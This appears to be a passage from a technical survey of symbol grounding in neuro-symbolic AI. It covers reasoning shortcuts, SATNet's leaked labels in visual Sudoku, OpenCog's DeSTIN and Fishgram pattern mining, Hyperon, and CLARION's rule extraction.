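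Even under these conditions, accuracy on the totals can overstate accuracy on the digits. The overview by Marconato and colleagues includes a theorem by Wang and colleagues showing that the error rate for digits is at most a constant times the square root of the error rate for totals. Ignoring the constant, if 1% of totals are wrong, about 10% of digits could be wrong.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed how to count the shortcuts in a task. Let α be a mapping from the true symbols to the ones the network assigns, and let β be the rule that turns symbols into an answer. The number of mappings that fit the training data is

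Σ_α 1[β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every combination *g* in the data],

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One of these mappings is the intended one and the others are shortcuts.

The exclusive-or of two binary digits is 0 for the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0). A network that reads both images together can map each pair to either of the two pairs with the same answer. This allows 2⁴ = 16 mappings, of which 15 are shortcuts that give the right answers while misreading at least one pair. If the same network reads each image separately, the only shortcut left is swapping 0 and 1. In digit addition, ten pairs add up to 9, so a network that reads both images together has 10¹⁰ mappings that give the right answer for that total alone.

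A symbol's place in the rules can therefore determine what it stands for, unless another meaning would fit the rules equally well. The digit 3 has a unique place in arithmetic, but other symbols have less distinctive roles. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The car can stop correctly every time while classifying pedestrians as red lights. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, it may drive at pedestrians. The car's explanations would also be misleading, since it would report a red light when it had stopped for a person.

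If the main training signal is the rule "if P, then Q", a network can also satisfy it by always outputting "not P", without ever learning Q. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from learning an unintended interpretation of the symbols.

### Visual Sudoku and the leaked labels

Even if the answers determine the symbols, training may fail to find them. The best-known case is SATNet, a neural network layer from 2019. It approximately solves the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that as many logical clauses as possible are satisfied. The clauses act as its rules, and it learns them during training.

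SATNet represents a Sudoku puzzle with 729 variables, one for each possible digit in each of the 81 cells. After training on 9,000 puzzles written as symbols, it solved 98.3% of 1,000 new ones. In the visual version, a neural network first read the digits from handwritten images, and SATNet's creators reported that the combined system solved 63.2% of puzzles. This was close to what they considered the limit, about 74.8%. Their digit network read 99.2% of single digits correctly, and an average puzzle starts with 36.2 filled cells, so the network would read a whole puzzle correctly 0.992^36.2 ≈ 74.8% of the time.

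Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found that SATNet's published code had leaked the digit labels. SATNet outputs all 81 cells, including those filled at the start, and training compared all of them with the finished puzzle. This was harmless for puzzles given as symbols, because SATNet copies the filled cells unchanged. For puzzles given as images, SATNet copies the digit network's reading of each filled cell, so comparing the output with the finished puzzle in effect gave the digit network the correct label for each image.

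Chang and colleagues excluded the filled cells from the comparison and trained the system from ten random starting points. The results, as percentages of test puzzles solved, were:

| | Labels leaked | Labels hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic Sudoku | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| Visual Sudoku | 11.9 | 0.0 |

Without the leak, the system did not solve even its training puzzles, and the digit network never read digits better than chance. The 11.9% is much lower than the published 63.2% because eight of the ten runs failed completely even with the leak. In the two that succeeded, the digit network first learned to read digits from the leaked labels, and SATNet began to solve puzzles only after that.

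This failure differs from a reasoning shortcut, which gives right answers. Under the real rules of Sudoku, the solutions would expose a misreading. If a network confused 3 with 7, for example, the solver would write 7 in an empty cell where the solution has 3. The answers contained information about the digits, but training did not extract it.

Chang and colleagues tested the difficulty on a simpler task, in which the system receives an image of a digit and must turn on one of ten output variables. A digit network turns the image into symbols, and SATNet has to learn which symbol goes with which output. An ordinary network without SATNet averaged 72.1% accuracy. When both parts of the SATNet system had a learning rate of 0.001, it averaged 19.9%, and nine of ten runs did no better than chance. Making the digit network learn a hundred times more slowly than SATNet raised the average to 96.3%.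 Changes to the training method and output layer raised it to 99.1%, but every version still failed at visual Sudoku.

The 99.1% is also weaker evidence of grounding than it seems. SATNet can learn any one-to-one connection between symbols and outputs, so the digit network could assign its symbols to the digits in any order. Success shows that the network gave the ten digits different symbols, but the meaning of each symbol depended on how SATNet used it.

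Chang and colleagues expected that grounding symbols without intermediate labels would probably require a significant breakthrough. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, addressed this with self-supervised training before the system starts on the puzzles. They report full accuracy on a harder version of the task that prevents label leakage, and that a proofreading step improved results further.

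### How often shortcuts occur

Training may not find a shortcut even when one exists. Marconato and colleagues (2023) measured how often it does on two tasks, digit addition and the exclusive-or of three binary digits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. They trained DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks on data containing every combination of symbols until they had 30 runs of each with nearly perfect answers.

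All the exclusive-or runs learned a shortcut. On the addition task, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog runs, 82.9% of the Semantic Loss runs and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks runs did too. When the researchers made the systems process each digit separately, every figure fell to 0%. The theory predicts this for three binary digits if the same mapping applies to all of them, because swapping 0 and 1 throughout turns an odd number of 1s into an even number and makes the answer wrong.

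Processing each part separately is therefore an effective remedy when an input divides neatly into parts and the data is complete. To test it with incomplete data, Marconato and colleagues trained the systems on only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A system trained on such data can swap even and odd digits and still answer correctly. For example, if it reads 4 as 5 and 8 as 7, it still gets the correct sum of 12.

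They scored the results with F₁, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many of the system's uses of a label are correct with how many of the true cases it finds. Although the scores for the totals were 85.1, 99.3 and 98.1, those for the digits were almost zero, far worse than guessing would produce. The systems were consistently reading digits as other digits. The table gives the scores for digits after adding different remedies, averaged over ten runs:

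| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rebuild the image | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Spread predictions over all digits | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Label some digits | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Spread predictions and label some digits | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No remedy was enough by itself, and the best combination depended on the system. Rebuilding the image prevents the network from giving two different digits the same symbol, because that symbol would not show which digit to draw, but the network can still swap the digits' symbols. Spreading predictions has the same weakness, since a network that uses all ten symbols equally often may still attach them to the wrong digits.

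### What the remedies cost

The most obvious remedy is to label the symbols directly, but this gives up much of the advantage of learning from answers and may take many labels. Marconato and colleagues note in their overview that a flexible enough network can fit the labelled combinations of symbols and misread the rest, so in the worst case people would have to label every combination. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of symbols.

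A second task can replace some of the labels. Marconato and colleagues trained systems on three pairs of digits and asked for the sum, the product, or both. All three systems scored 0.0 on the digits with sums alone, between 37.6 and 78.1 with products alone, and between 98.3 and 99.8 with both. Two tasks act like one task with a stricter rule, because a mapping must fit both.

However, not every second task rules out the wrong mappings. Suppose the system learns the sums of 4 and 5 and of 3 and 2, and also whether the first digit is larger. It can still read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. The overview recommends learning products instead of the comparison. With these two pairs, the system could still swap 4 with 5, because neither sums nor products depend on order, although the overview states that only the intended mapping gives the right answers. A third pair that links the two, such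 as 4 and 3, would rule out the swap.

Classifying by prototype requires fewer labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes a system that classifies an image by its distance from a few labelled examples of each symbol. If the images of each symbol form a separate cluster in the network's embedding space, one labelled prototype per symbol can, according to the overview, reduce the number of shortcuts as much as labelling everything. Assuming such clusters is reasonable for digits but less so for concepts such as "the road is clear", which has no typical appearance.

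Other remedies require knowledge instead of labels. An engineer could add the rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once, which would help distinguish red lights from pedestrians if pedestrians sometimes appear with a green light. Nobody can add such a rule to arithmetic without changing the arithmetic itself. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) instead uses an ontology, a formal description of how concepts relate, to make some combinations of symbols more likely during training without forbidding the others.

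### Real driving scenes

The driving example is based on BDD-OIA, a collection of real road scenes. A system has to predict whether the car can move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. Marconato and colleagues gave DeepProbLog 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether there is an obstacle, and rules that connect them to the four actions. The table shows the F₁ scores on new scenes:

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
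|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Answers, with predictions spread | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Answers and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Answers and concept labels, with predictions spread | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by about three. Someone who judged the systems only by their driving decisions would therefore choose those with the worst concepts. Shortcuts don't account for all the remaining errors. When the researchers trained the network on the concept labels alone, it scored 60.3, and they found that the labels for turning left were often wrong.

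Of the remedies the overview compares, four had been tested on BDD-OIA, including concept labels and prototypes, and none prevented every shortcut. *Right for the Right Reasons* reports significantly better concepts on BDD-OIA with very few labels, so prototypes help but do not solve the problem. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) provide adjustable tasks for such comparisons and call high-quality concepts "a far-from-solved problem" for purely neural systems too.

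### Knowing which symbols are doubtful

If removing a shortcut is impractical, the system could at least assign low confidence to the affected symbols. In the exclusive-or task, for example, a system shown a 1 and a 0 should assign a probability of 0.5 to each of the readings "1 and 0" and "0 and 1", since both give the correct answer.

Many systems, including DeepProbLog, assign a probability to each symbol independently, so they cannot split all the probability evenly between the readings "0 and 1" and "1 and 0". If each image is a 1 with probability 0.5, the readings "1 and 1" and "0 and 0" also get 0.25 each, and the correct answer gets only 0.5. Training can raise that figure by making the system certain of one reading, which may be the wrong one. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) proves that such systems can recognise their own shortcuts only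 in extremely rare cases.

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) proposes training several concept networks that all give the right answers but differ as much as possible in their symbols. One network might read pedestrians as red lights and another might read red lights as pedestrians, while both recognise green lights. Their average is uncertain about the first two concepts and confident about the third. According to the overview, five to ten networks are enough, and fewer labels are needed if people label only the uncertain concepts. But agreement among the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

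*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a method that does not need several networks. The method starts with every symbol hidden and reveals them in steps, so a later symbol can depend on an earlier one. After reading the first image as 1, for example, it can read the second as 0. The overview reports that this method matches or improves on BEARS in how reliable its confidence is and how well it recognises concepts under new conditions.

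Engineers can also look for shortcuts before training. A program that accompanies the benchmarks of Bortolotti and colleagues estimates how many a task allows. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the question as a constraint satisfaction problem and, according to the overview, offers a procedure that checks whether a task has any shortcuts, meaning whether the rules allow any mapping other than the intended one. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) looks for general conditions under which the rules determine the concepts, and counts shortcuts that differ only by a symmetry of the rules as one.

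### When the rules are learned too

So far, except in SATNet's case, people have supplied correct rules. If a system has to learn both the rules and the symbols, wrong rules can compensate for wrong symbols. In the overview's example, a system learns to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd, and its training pairs are both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. It can fit all of these pairs perfectly with wrong symbols and wrong rules, and then give the impossible answer −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. Labelling the symbols helps less here, because a system with accurate symbols may still have learned the wrong rules.

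Large pre-trained models are a cheaper source of labels because they have already learned to match many images with words. Marconato and colleagues expect these models to provide useful concepts in some domains, but cite evidence that they can fail to identify even basic visual concepts. Training would then treat those mistakes as correct labels. The problem remained open in November 2026, when *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) listed shared meaning between the neural and symbolic parts among the field's challenges.

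## OpenCog: mining symbols from a vision network

A system that learns from answers needs people to choose its symbols in advance. In *Perception Processing for General Intelligence* (2012), Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher behind the OpenCog project, instead proposed letting a vision network learn from unlabeled images and then searching its internal states for recurring patterns that could serve as symbols.

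Goertzel first sorted views on how symbolic and subsymbolic processing fit together. Some researchers hold that symbols and reasoning are the core of human-level intelligence, and that perception only prepares their input or carries out their results. Others hold that subsymbolic learning is the core, and that symbols emerge from it when needed or form a thin layer on top of it. A third group treats the two as different subsystems, which either work as nearly separate modules or run partly on their own while coordinating closely. Goertzel chose the closely coordinated version.

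Goertzel accepted that subsymbolic abilities evolved first and occupy most of the human brain, but did not think this settled how symbolic and subsymbolic processes work together in everyday thought. He based his case for close coordination on a hypothesis he calls cognitive synergy, described in *A Novel Strategy for Hybridizing Subsymbolic and Symbolic Learning and Representation* (Goertzel, 2011). According to this hypothesis, when one learning process makes slow progress, a system can often get further by converting the relevant knowledge into a form that suits another process. For example, a vision network that confuses mugs with small vases might benefit from a reasoning program's knowledge that the objects are on a shelf for drinking vessels.

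OpenCog is an open-source framework that combines several AI methods, including logical inference and evolutionary program search. These methods share a knowledge store called the Atomspace, a network in which one link can join more than two nodes and can have weights such as a probability. In 2012 OpenCog controlled characters in a virtual world, where the game engine supplied the positions of objects. The Atomspace could easily have stored the household robot's above(cup, table), but nothing in OpenCog could have derived it from a camera image.

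Harnad had warned against building a reasoning system first and connecting it to the senses later. Goertzel also thought it inadequate to just feed a vision network's output into a reasoning program, so in his design the network and the program change each other.

### How DeSTIN processes an image

The design's vision network is DeSTIN, a hierarchy of identical processing nodes that Itamar Arel and colleagues developed. A node in the bottom layer receives the pixels of one small region over a short period. It compares them with a library of typical patterns, called centroids because each is the centre of a cluster of earlier inputs, and computes how probable each pattern is. These probabilities are the node's belief state. A node in the next layer covers a larger region and does the same with the belief states of the nodes below it. Each node also receives the belief state of the node above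 as context.

Goertzel wanted to modify DeSTIN so that all its nodes share one library of centroids and can match a pattern even if it is rotated or sheared. The rim of a cup would then match the same centroid on the left of the image as on the right. With separate libraries, the two rims could have unrelated centroid numbers, and a search for recurring patterns would miss their similarity.

He expected DeSTIN to form structures for natural categories, such as chairs and people, after processing varied scenes. There was little evidence for this, because although DeSTIN had done well on small test problems, in July 2011 researchers were only starting to try it on data from robots.

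### Turning the network's states into predicates

The next step rewrites DeSTIN's states as statements that OpenCog can store. For instance, hasCentroid(N, 6) means node N matches pattern 6, and hasNorthNeighborCentroid(N, 3) means the node north of N matches pattern 3. Other predicates cover N's remaining neighbours and the node above it in the hierarchy.

OpenCog then searches a collection of stored states for combinations of these statements that occur unusually often. Goertzel gives an example that joins five statements about the variables N and M, which can stand for any two nodes in the same layer. The combination is true of a pair if M lies directly north of N, the parents of both nodes match pattern 5, M matches pattern 6, and the node west of M matches pattern 4. If it is true of unusually many pairs, OpenCog stores it as a pattern.

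The centroid numbers are as arbitrary as the code indices of vector quantisation, but OpenCog's rules can combine these statements with others, and each statement is true or false of a particular image. The statements are therefore closer to Harnad's idea of a symbol than a grid of codes is. But so far they describe only how patches are arranged in an image, and no token stands for an object such as a cup.

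### Finding frequent combinations with Fishgram

The program for this search is Fishgram, which O'Neill, Goertzel and colleagues (2012) describe in *Pattern Mining for General Intelligence*. It works as follows:

1. It collects the single relations in the Atomspace, replacing particular objects with variables.
2. It extends each relation with another that shares at least one variable, which prevents it from joining unrelated facts.
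3. It discards combinations with fewer than a chosen number of examples.
4. It extends the surviving combinations by one more relation, and repeats this until none are left.

Fishgram examines all short combinations before any long ones, because the useful regularities in an agent's experience tend to be compact and frequent. The number of candidates can still grow very quickly. Adding a condition to a pattern about one object can only reduce the number of examples, as when "edible" becomes "edible battery". Adding a second object can increase that number, because each battery may be near several other things.

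O'Neill and colleagues tested Fishgram on about five minutes of a simulated robot's activity in a virtual house containing 32 objects. It found that batteries were edible for the robot. Further code used combinations like this to produce a rule that eating an edible battery increases the robot's energy. The virtual world had supplied the labels "battery" and "edible", so the test shows that Fishgram can find regularities among existing symbols, not that it can obtain symbols from images.

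Fishgram also has two limitations that matter for vision. First, it cannot handle patterns involving numerical quantities, so it would probably treat a node that matches a centroid with probability 0.55 like one that matches it with probability 0.95. Second, the frequent combinations it finds may be uninteresting. O'Neill and colleagues give the example of people breathing while they type. Suppose someone types 20% of the time, breathes all the time, and moves their hands 40% of the time, including whenever they type. "Typing and breathing" and "typing and moving hands" each occur 20% of the time. If the activities were unrelated, typing would coincide with breathing 1 × 0.2 = 20% of the time and with hand movement 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of the time, so only hand movement is connected with typing. Similarly, a robot in a white kitchen that looked only for frequent combinations might mostly learn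 that patches of wall lie next to other patches of wall. O'Neill and colleagues propose using interaction information, which extends this comparison of actual and expected frequencies to more than two predicates.

### From a person's nose to a rabbit's

OpenCog's inference engine, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), then reasons about the stored patterns. It attaches uncertainty to each premise and calculates how uncertain the conclusion is.

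Suppose centroid 5 represents a person's nose and centroid 617 a rabbit's. They look different, so DeSTIN might not treat them as similar. But if people use the word "nose" when they point to either, PLN can infer that the two centroids are probably similar. It can then copy the pattern above, replacing 5 with 617, which gives OpenCog a pattern for rabbits that it did not find in the images.

This inference could easily go wrong. The new pattern still contains centroids 6 and 4, which may represent patches of human skin. If so, few rabbits will match it. The system has to check this candidate pattern against more images, and Goertzel does not report such a check.

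In this example, DeSTIN can learn the two visual patterns without labels, but they are grouped together because people call both of them noses. Children learn much of their vocabulary in the same way, so this is a sensible method for a robot. It would not satisfy Taddeo and Floridi, who do not allow a solution to take meanings from outside the system.

### Sending concepts back to the vision network

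In most of the designs so far, information flows upwards from images to symbols. Goertzel also wanted to add OpenCog's predicates to DeSTIN's library, so that a node would test its input against them as well as against its centroids. His example is a simplified face, with either two eyes or a pair of sunglasses above a nose, and the nose above a mouth. In ordinary logical notation, the definition is roughly

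above(E, N) ∧ above(N, M) ∧ nose(N) ∧ mouth(M) ∧ [sunglasses(E) ∨ (eye(E₁) ∧ eye(E₂) ∧ next_to(E₁, E₂))],

where E is the region around the eyes, and E₁ and E₂ are parts of it. (Goertzel's own version checks only that E₁ is an eye, which is probably a slip.) The predicates for eyes, noses and mouths refer to patterns that DeSTIN has learned.

When the camera records someone in sunglasses, the two-eyes condition is false, but sunglasses(E) is true and the other conditions hold, so the image counts as a face. A photograph of a nose above a pair of eyes fails because the parts are in the wrong order. Harnad's definition of "zebra" had no condition on how the parts are arranged. In this design, however, people have to supply the relations "above" and "next to".

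DeSTIN's centroids cannot express "or" directly. DeSTIN would need separate sets of centroids for faces with eyes and faces with sunglasses, unless it had already learned a pattern that covered both. The number of sets grows with the number of alternatives. If the eye region has two possible forms, the nose three and the mouth four, there are 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 kinds of face, but a predicate needs to list only 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 alternatives.

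Goertzel proposes learning definitions like this through pattern mining. But Fishgram finds only conjunctions, in which every condition must hold, and the face example depends on a disjunction. Fishgram could find "eyes above a nose above a mouth" and "sunglasses above a nose above a mouth" as separate patterns. Another part of OpenCog would then have to combine them because they share a nose and a mouth, and the paper does not describe that step.

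Goertzel says the extra predicates help only if many of the system's images fit descriptions containing "or" or "not". In a simpler visual world, DeSTIN would do just as well without them, and they would be "a needless complication". He also leaves open whether human-like vision needs them at all. The case for them has probably weakened since 2012, because he compared them with DeSTIN, which he describes as an elaborate form of nearest-neighbour search. A modern vision network can learn weights that make the same unit respond to eyes and to sunglasses, so it can represent some disjunctions without an explicit formula.

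### What the researchers built

In 2012, most of this existed only as a design. A Google Summer of Code project had begun making DeSTIN's states easier to analyse and applying Fishgram to them, but OpenCog could not yet send concepts back to DeSTIN.

A year later, Goertzel, Sanders and O'Neill (2013), in *Integrating Deep Learning Based Perception with Probabilistic Logic via Frequent Pattern Mining*, reported a working connection from images to logic. They gave DeSTIN seven black-and-white images of simple letters and stored its states as trees. Instead of Fishgram, they used an existing program by Yun Chi that finds frequent subtrees, which are branching patterns that recur in several trees. It found eight, and PLN used them to estimate how similar the images were. Four of the images contained these subtrees:

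| Image | Frequent subtrees |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 6 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 7 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 5 |

PLN gives each conclusion a strength, which works like a probability, and a confidence, which depends on the amount of evidence. The published values match a calculation in which the strength is the number of subtrees that two images share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If that second number is *n*, the confidence is *n* / (*n* + 5). Images 3 and 5 share two subtrees out of four, so the strength is 2/4 = 0.5 and the confidence is 4/9 ≈ 0.444. Images 1 and 2 share all three of theirs, so the strength is 1 and the confidence is 3/8 = 0.375.

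One of those two images is a C and the other is an O, so PLN inferred, with low confidence, that a C and an O are the same. Goertzel and colleagues argue that the system had too little data, and that it is reasonable to guess that a C is a partly hidden O. Too little data is a plausible explanation, because a subtree representing the gap in the C might have appeared in only one image and so would not have counted as frequent. More images of Cs could have made it frequent, but they did not test this in the paper.

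The experiment shows that a program can turn a vision network's states into logical statements and draw conclusions from them. Goertzel and colleagues call it a "toy" example. They did not count correct and incorrect judgements, so it provides no evidence that the conclusions are accurate. They also did not compare PLN's similarities with what DeSTIN could have produced alone.

The feedback from OpenCog to DeSTIN was still missing. Goertzel and colleagues expected that, without this feedback, the system could imitate the recognition people achieve within about half a second, but would need it for harder cases. In their example, a robot that sees a half-hidden object on a dark desk may infer that it is a purse if it knows that a woman has just left the desk. They proposed showing a robot objects in different lighting and with different parts hidden, and comparing its performance with and without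 feedback. This would be a good test, particularly if some objects were unexpected, because the feedback could also make the robot mistake a camera case for a purse.

### A separate hierarchy for translation

In 2011 Goertzel proposed a third structure between DeSTIN and OpenCog. He argued that reasoning programs are poorly equipped to handle a stream of numerical vectors, and that a vision network should not have to interpret symbolic commands. The third structure would have layers like DeSTIN's, but its nodes would contain small networks of labelled relations instead of numbers.

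Part of the motivation was that a DeSTIN node covers a fixed region, so it is awkward for representing two eyes whose spacing varies. A node in the translating hierarchy could instead store horizontally_aligned(N₁, N₂), which fits eyes at any distance. This relation fails when the person tilts their head, so Goertzel also suggested relations that do not depend on a fixed direction, such as two lines being perpendicular. For a face, these could be the line between the eyes and the line from the nose to the mouth.

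DeSTIN would first learn from images, and a mining program would then search its states for frequent arrangements. Each arrangement would become a node in the translating hierarchy. These nodes would cluster their own inputs, as DeSTIN's nodes do, and the clusters would be starting points for another search of DeSTIN's states.

The translating hierarchy would also influence what DeSTIN recognises. A DeSTIN node calculates with prior probabilities, its estimates before it considers the new input, and the existing version gave all patterns equal priors. Goertzel proposed giving higher priors to patterns in the translating hierarchy. Suppose a bowl is three times as likely as a cup to produce a particular dim image. With equal priors, the probability that the object is a cup is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. If the robot's knowledge of this shelf gives cups a prior of 0.9 and bowls 0.1, the probability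 for the same image becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 3) = 0.75. This is helpful if the shelf usually holds cups, but harmful if someone has just put a bowl there.

Goertzel planned similar hierarchies for movements and goals. Most of the 2011 design was unimplemented, and by 2012 he had dropped the separate structure. The predicates in OpenCog, and the copies that OpenCog would send to DeSTIN, took over its role. The system then has one fewer structure to keep consistent, but DeSTIN's nodes have to evaluate logical predicates, which they were not designed to do. Goertzel did not compare the two versions in an experiment.

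### OpenCog Hyperon

Hyperon is the successor to the original OpenCog software. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes an Atomspace that is now a metagraph, a network whose links can also connect to other links. Programs in Hyperon's language, MeTTa, are stored in the Atomspace as part of this network. They work by rewriting parts of the network, so they can modify other programs and themselves.

Large pre-trained networks have changed the plan for perception. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Goertzel proposed a "Neural Space" that would connect outside networks, including language models, to the Atomspace by translating between ordinary language and MeTTa. If the household robot used a network that can describe images, the network might output "There is a cup on the table", and the translator would store (above cup table). The robot could also query the network from the Atomspace. The 2012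 design had to discover that certain patches form a cup, while this one gets the word "cup" from a network that learned it from people's writing. The newer design is more practical, but it relies on the outside network to connect the word to cups.

The paper also suggests that OpenCog's logical reasoning could guide the retraining of a language model. This resembles the plan to send concepts back to DeSTIN to influence how it interprets a single image, but here the guidance would affect the model's weights.

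The project released a whitepaper in late 2025. According to Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes*, a second-hand summary, Hyperon connects to neural networks in two ways. Developers can wrap an existing network so that reasoning programs can access its embeddings and activations. They can also run a network inside the Atomspace with QuantiMORK, which stores the network's numbers in the same database as the symbols. QuantiMORK supports predictive coding, a form of learning in which parts of a network adjust to reduce their prediction errors. *ActPC-Chem* (2024) proposes a version of predictive coding for systems of rewrite rules, as a possible core for PRIMUS, the cognitive architecture the project is building on Hyperon. *ActPC-Geom* (2025) proposes ways to speed up predictive coding.

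An article on MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, describes the result as having no translation layers between its symbolic and neural parts. Shared storage removes the need to copy data between programs, but it does not determine what the data represents. If a network's activations and the token "cup" are in the same database, some process still has to identify which activations occur when a cup is present, which was the purpose of mining DeSTIN's states.

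Developers can use Hyperon. Robotics & Automation News reported that the SingularityNET Foundation, which Goertzel leads, and its partners presented a first alpha version at the Web Summit in Lisbon. IT Brief UK reported that the release included improved versions of the Atomspace and MeTTa. Goertzel told DL News that a new storage engine makes the Atomspace fast and that a distributed version can spread it across clusters of computers. A large system would need speed and scale, but neither concerns whether its symbols refer to the right objects.

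Knowt's summary also lists pilot projects in games, social robotics, bioinformatics and mathematics, but gives no measured results. Social robotics is the most relevant to grounding, because a robot has to connect its symbols to what its sensors detect. A useful test would measure how often the robot applies the right symbol to unfamiliar objects, and whether adding the Atomspace makes it more accurate than the neural network alone.

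## CLARION, ACT-R, Soar, Spaun and NARS

OpenCog's designers hoped to find symbols by searching a vision network for recurring patterns. CLARION, ACT-R, Soar, Spaun and NARS get their symbols in other ways. Each is a cognitive architecture, a fixed overall design for memory, perception, reasoning and action that is meant to support many abilities. Researchers built several of them to model human thinking, so published tests often compare the system's behaviour with people's and less often measure how reliably its symbols pick out the right objects.

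### CLARION: rules from successful actions

CLARION, designed by the cognitive scientist Ron Sun, has two levels. A neural network at the lower level learns how good each action is in each situation. The upper level holds explicit rules, such as "if the handle is on the left, grasp from the left". Most models of skill learning start with explicit rules that become automatic through practice. *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning* (Sun, Merrill and Peterson, 1998) cites experiments in which people learned complex tasks without being able to state any rules, and describes how CLARION acquires a skill first and then derives explicit rules from it.

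The lower level uses Q-learning, a method for learning from rewards. *Q*(*x*, *a*) estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action *a* in situation *x*, with later rewards counting for less. After the action, the agent receives a reward *r* and finds itself in a new situation *y*. Training then reduces the difference

δ = *r* + γ max_*b* *Q*(*y*, *b*) − *Q*(*x*, *a*),

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

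Suppose the household robot faces a white cup with its handle on the left and grasps it from the left, an action to which the network assigns a value of 0.2. The robot lifts the cup and receives a reward of 1. The best action in the new situation, carrying the cup to the table, has a value of 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the reward plus the discounted value of that next action is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, which is 1.25 more than the current value of the grasp. If each update closes a tenth of this gap, the value of the grasp rises to 0.325.

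When the difference exceeds a threshold and no existing rule covers the case, CLARION writes a rule that copies the situation exactly: if the handle is on the left and the cup is white, grasp from the left. This rule is too narrow, because the cup's colour is irrelevant. To refine it, CLARION counts how often the action had a good result when the condition held (PM) and how often it had a bad one (NM). It keeps the same counts for every variant that adds or removes one value, and compares two conditions *A* and *B* by

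IG(*A*, *B*) = log₂ [(PM_*A* + 1) / (PM_*A* + NM_*A* + 2)] − log₂ [(PM_*B* + 1) / (PM_*B* + NM_*B* + 2)].

Each fraction is a cautious estimate of a success rate. Suppose grasping from the left worked for all six white cups with the handle on the left, which gives 7/8 ≈ 0.88. It worked for all nine white or red cups with the handle on the left, which gives 10/11 ≈ 0.91, but for only 10 of 20 objects overall, which gives 0.5. The white-cup rule beats always grasping from the left by log₂(0.875/0.5) ≈ 0.81. If that is enough to count as successful, CLARION looks for a better variant, finds that "white or red" scores slightly higher, and widens the rule to include red cups.

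Suppose the rule later covers blue cups too, and someone replaces the blue cups with heavier ones that slip. The rule now has four successes and eight failures, which gives 5/14 ≈ 0.36, worse than always grasping from the left. Without the blue cups it would have four successes and one failure, which gives 5/7 ≈ 0.71, so CLARION removes "blue" from the condition.

CLARION learns which combinations of features matter for an action, but it does not learn the features themselves. Wilson, Helie and Sun explain in *The Action-Centered Subsystem* that each situation reaches the network as a list of pairs such as (colour, white), with one input node per pair. A concept at the upper level is a node linked to such pairs, so a table might be described as large, white and four-legged. Some other program has to turn a camera image into "white". The designer also chooses the rewards, and Taddeo and Floridi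 object in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* that this brings in meaning from outside the system.

The two levels influence each other. To choose an action, CLARION can add a weighted vote from the rules to the network's values, and a rule can also veto an action. If someone gives the upper level a rule directly, the lower level gradually absorbs it through practice.

Sun and colleagues compared ten people with ten runs of the model on steering a simulated submarine through 60 mines. The player had only gauges for sonar, fuel, direction and distance, and the mines moved before every attempt. The learning curves of people and model correlated at between 0.82 and 0.91, but curves that rise with practice usually correlate well. The effects of changing the task are more informative. A second task slowed learning for both, and explaining some attempts aloud helped both. People who had to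 explain 15 of their 25 attempts succeeded only about 10% of the time, against 33% for those who explained fewer. To reproduce these effects, the researchers adjusted how easily the model formed rules in each condition, so the match partly reflects their settings.

Another comparison bears more directly on where the rules come from. In one task, people control a simulated sugar factory whose output depends on the workforce, the previous output and chance. In a second version, the same equation governs a simulated person. Sun, in *From Hybrid Systems to Hybrid Cognitive Architectures*, fitted CLARION to people's scores under four kinds of training. Besides extracting rules from the network, this version also generated rules independently of the network and kept those that worked:

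| Version of the model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Network with both kinds of rule | 0.113 |
| Network with independently generated rules only | 0.384 |
| Network with extracted rules only | 1.231 |

Both kinds of rule improved the fit, but removing the extracted rules worsened it much less. In this task, at least, the process meant to draw explicit knowledge from experience was the less important source of that knowledge.

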